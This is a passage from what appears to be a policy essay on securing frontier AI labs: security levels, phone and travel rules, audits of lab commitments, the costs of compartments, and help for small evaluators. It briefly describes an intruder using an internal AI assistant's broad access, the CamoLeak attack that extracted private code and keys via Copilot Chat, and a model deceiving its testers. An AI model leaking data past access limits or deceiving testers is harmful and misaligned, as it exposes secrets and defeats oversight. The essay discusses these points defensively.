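An internal AI assistant can also undermine compartments if it can search all of the company's code, because an intruder with one employee's login can ask it about projects that the employee isn't allowed to see. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called CamoLeak, which extracted code and secret keys from private repositories through GitHub's Copilot Chat. It is safest to give the assistant no more access than the person using it has.

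### Phones, meetings and travel

The benchmarks for insights contain many rules that affect phones and daily life:

| Level | Phones and personal devices | Meetings, remote work and travel |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | No rule specific to phones | No specific rule |
| SL2 | The lab manages phones that open research systems and can wipe them remotely; no sensitive research in text messages, personal email or unmanaged apps | Training on how adversaries collect information |
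| SL3 | No personal devices for AI research; locked-down work email on phones, or none | Screens and whiteboards hidden from outside view; clear desks |
| SL4 | A hardened mode on phones used for research; personal phones and wearables stay outside secure areas | Soundproof rooms for the most sensitive discussions; approval for foreign travel; remote work only from approved fixed offices |
| SL5 | Research shared only in approved secure places | No remote work on insights; travel bans for some roles; possibly housing on site |

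Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe these benchmarks as a rough tool. The benchmarks summarise expert judgement and are not a tested standard, and they don't rank the measures within a level. A lab may choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights.

The SL3 rules stop personal phones from connecting to research systems, but they don't keep them out of rooms where staff discuss research. An infected phone could record a conversation about the training recipe without connecting to the lab's network. The benchmarks don't ban personal phones from any area until SL4, although some OC3 attackers can buy spyware of OC4 quality. A lab aiming for SL3 should adopt phone-free rooms early. It would need lockers for the phones and a landline for urgent calls, such as one from a child's school.

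The ban also has to cover watches, earphones and visitors' devices. Laptops have microphones too, so banning phones helps little if people bring personal laptops into the room. Iran's early smartphone ban covered officials but not their bodyguards, and a lab could make the same mistake by leaving out assistants or security staff.

Travel creates a different problem because other people may handle the devices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that officials often search devices at airports, and that capable attackers can get at devices left in hotel rooms. Their benchmarks include travel approvals and bans but not loan devices, which would be a milder measure.

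For travel, a lab could lend staff a phone and laptop that contain only the files needed for the trip and use a temporary account. After the trip, the lab would close the account and keep the devices off its network. If an official took either device away, an examiner should inspect it before anyone wipes it. The arrangement fails if the traveller also brings their usual phone, or logs in to their full mailbox from the loan laptop to get an old attachment.

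### What the labs have promised

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both link a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards the company commits to. RAND found in 2024 that such policies often define their levels by which attackers the company should keep out, but didn't yet contain concrete plans for keeping them out.

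A promise to protect a model from "state attackers" is ambiguous, because stopping a routine operation by a capable state takes RAND's security level 4 (SL4), while stopping one of its top-priority operations takes SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A lab that offers its model online and claims to stop such a state would therefore need to explain what it has built since then.

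Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers probably have the SL1 and SL2 measures already. That expectation is reasonable, but it isn't based on an inspection. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that some companies have made voluntary security commitments, but that competition and inconsistent approaches raise doubts about whether self-regulation is enough.

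Publishing every detail of a lab's defences would help attackers, but the lab could still state which class of attacker it expects to stop and let an independent auditor check the claim in confidence. The auditor would need to test the systems as well as read the policy, because a rule that two people must approve access to the weights gives little protection if one administrator can switch it off.

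### What the restrictions cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts mostly agreed about how expensive the strictest measures are but disagreed about whether the insights are worth the expense. Experts with a traditional cybersecurity background were more doubtful about soundproofing and shielded rooms, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential against states.

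The most obvious drawback of compartments is slower research. A researcher who could have asked a colleague over lunch may have to wait for a written summary, which may omit the detail that would have solved the problem. Compartments are especially awkward in AI because improvements often come from combining work on data, training and model design. If a secret will be out of date in six months, a lab may lose more from the delays than it gains from the protection.

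Secrecy can also make models less safe. If one team sees a model deceive its testers, the explanation may be in another team's compartment, which the first team can't read. At SL4, the lab reviews papers, blog posts and social media that might touch on sensitive research, and a manager could use such a review to block an embarrassing safety result. One remedy is to let reviewers remove exact prompts and training details but not the conclusion, and to let researchers appeal to someone outside research management. A few safety staff also need access across compartments. That access makes them some of the most valuable targets in the company, which is a reason to protect their phones especially well.

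The intrusion into private life becomes severe at SL4, where the benchmark includes a surveillance programme that combines data on building entry, travel, unusual meetings and the content of communications. Staff who know the most sensitive insights must also disclose relationships that could create conflicts or expose them to coercion. These measures might reveal that a foreign service is pressuring an employee, but they also create a file of affairs, debts and family ties that would be very useful to that service if it breached the lab's systems. A lab that collects this information should keep as little as possible and store it separately from ordinary personnel records.

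At SL5, a lab would limit certain insights to people cleared by a single country and would not routinely share them with foreign staff. This might reduce the risk of coercion through relatives abroad. But it would exclude people who have done nothing wrong, and a field that recruits internationally would lose much of its talent.

Below SL5, a lab can base access on role and run the same background checks on everyone in that role. It should explain any extra restriction to the person it affects and review it after a fixed period. SL2 already includes a way for staff to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without retaliation, and this protection matters more as surveillance increases.

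### What can ten people afford?

A ten-person evaluation nonprofit can adopt most of the SL2 measures that affect phones and accounts, even though it can't build shielded rooms or employ analysts to watch its network at night. It can buy everyone two hardware keys, manage the phones and laptops that hold test results, encrypt their disks and close accounts promptly when someone leaves. It can use a box outside the meeting room in place of a phone locker.

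A lab's best protection is to hold fewer secrets for less time. Suppose that all ten people have access to dangerous test results for a year. If each phone has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will be. If only three people have access for two months, the chance falls to about 0.25%. The real benefit would be smaller, because a phone may already be infected when the work begins, and an attacker may concentrate on the weeks before a model's release.

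The shorter period is possible if the nonprofit deletes its copies after the project. The developer can keep the sensitive material on its own servers and supply laptops for evaluators to work on it there. This shifts much of the cost to the developer, which can afford it.

Working on the developer's system also lets the developer watch the evaluators judging its model. The evaluators could run dangerous tests on that system and write their conclusions on their own computers. They should also agree with the developer in advance on which results they may keep, so that the developer can't delete the evidence behind a critical report.

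### What governments could supply

Mitch and colleagues examined seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and developed four options for AI. The strictest is a legal standard for developers of high-risk models, with government audits, inspections and penetration tests. It would provide the most security and impose the greatest burden. A second option would cover only developers that want to sell to the federal government, and a third would let the industry certify its own members.

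The lightest option is voluntary cooperation. Governments could help write standards, share intelligence, test labs' defences and give labs access to official vetting of staff. Labs would choose what to adopt, so security would still vary from lab to lab.

Intelligence may be the most useful thing a government can contribute on compromised phones. An agency might know that a foreign service is collecting researchers' phone numbers, or that a new exploit is in use, long before a lab could find out. It won't always share this, particularly if it uses the same flaw in its own operations. Government vetting is harder to accept, because it gives the government personal information about people whose work may include criticising it.

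Small evaluators need practical help more than another standard. A government could pay for their managed devices and examine their phones after a warning, much as CERT-FR offers help to anyone in France who receives one. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching security requirements to an organisation's risk and capacity. These criteria conflict for a ten-person evaluator, which may hold knowledge as dangerous as a large lab's with almost none of the lab's money. Lowering the requirements would leave that knowledge exposed, so the developer or the government should pay for the security the evaluator cannot afford.
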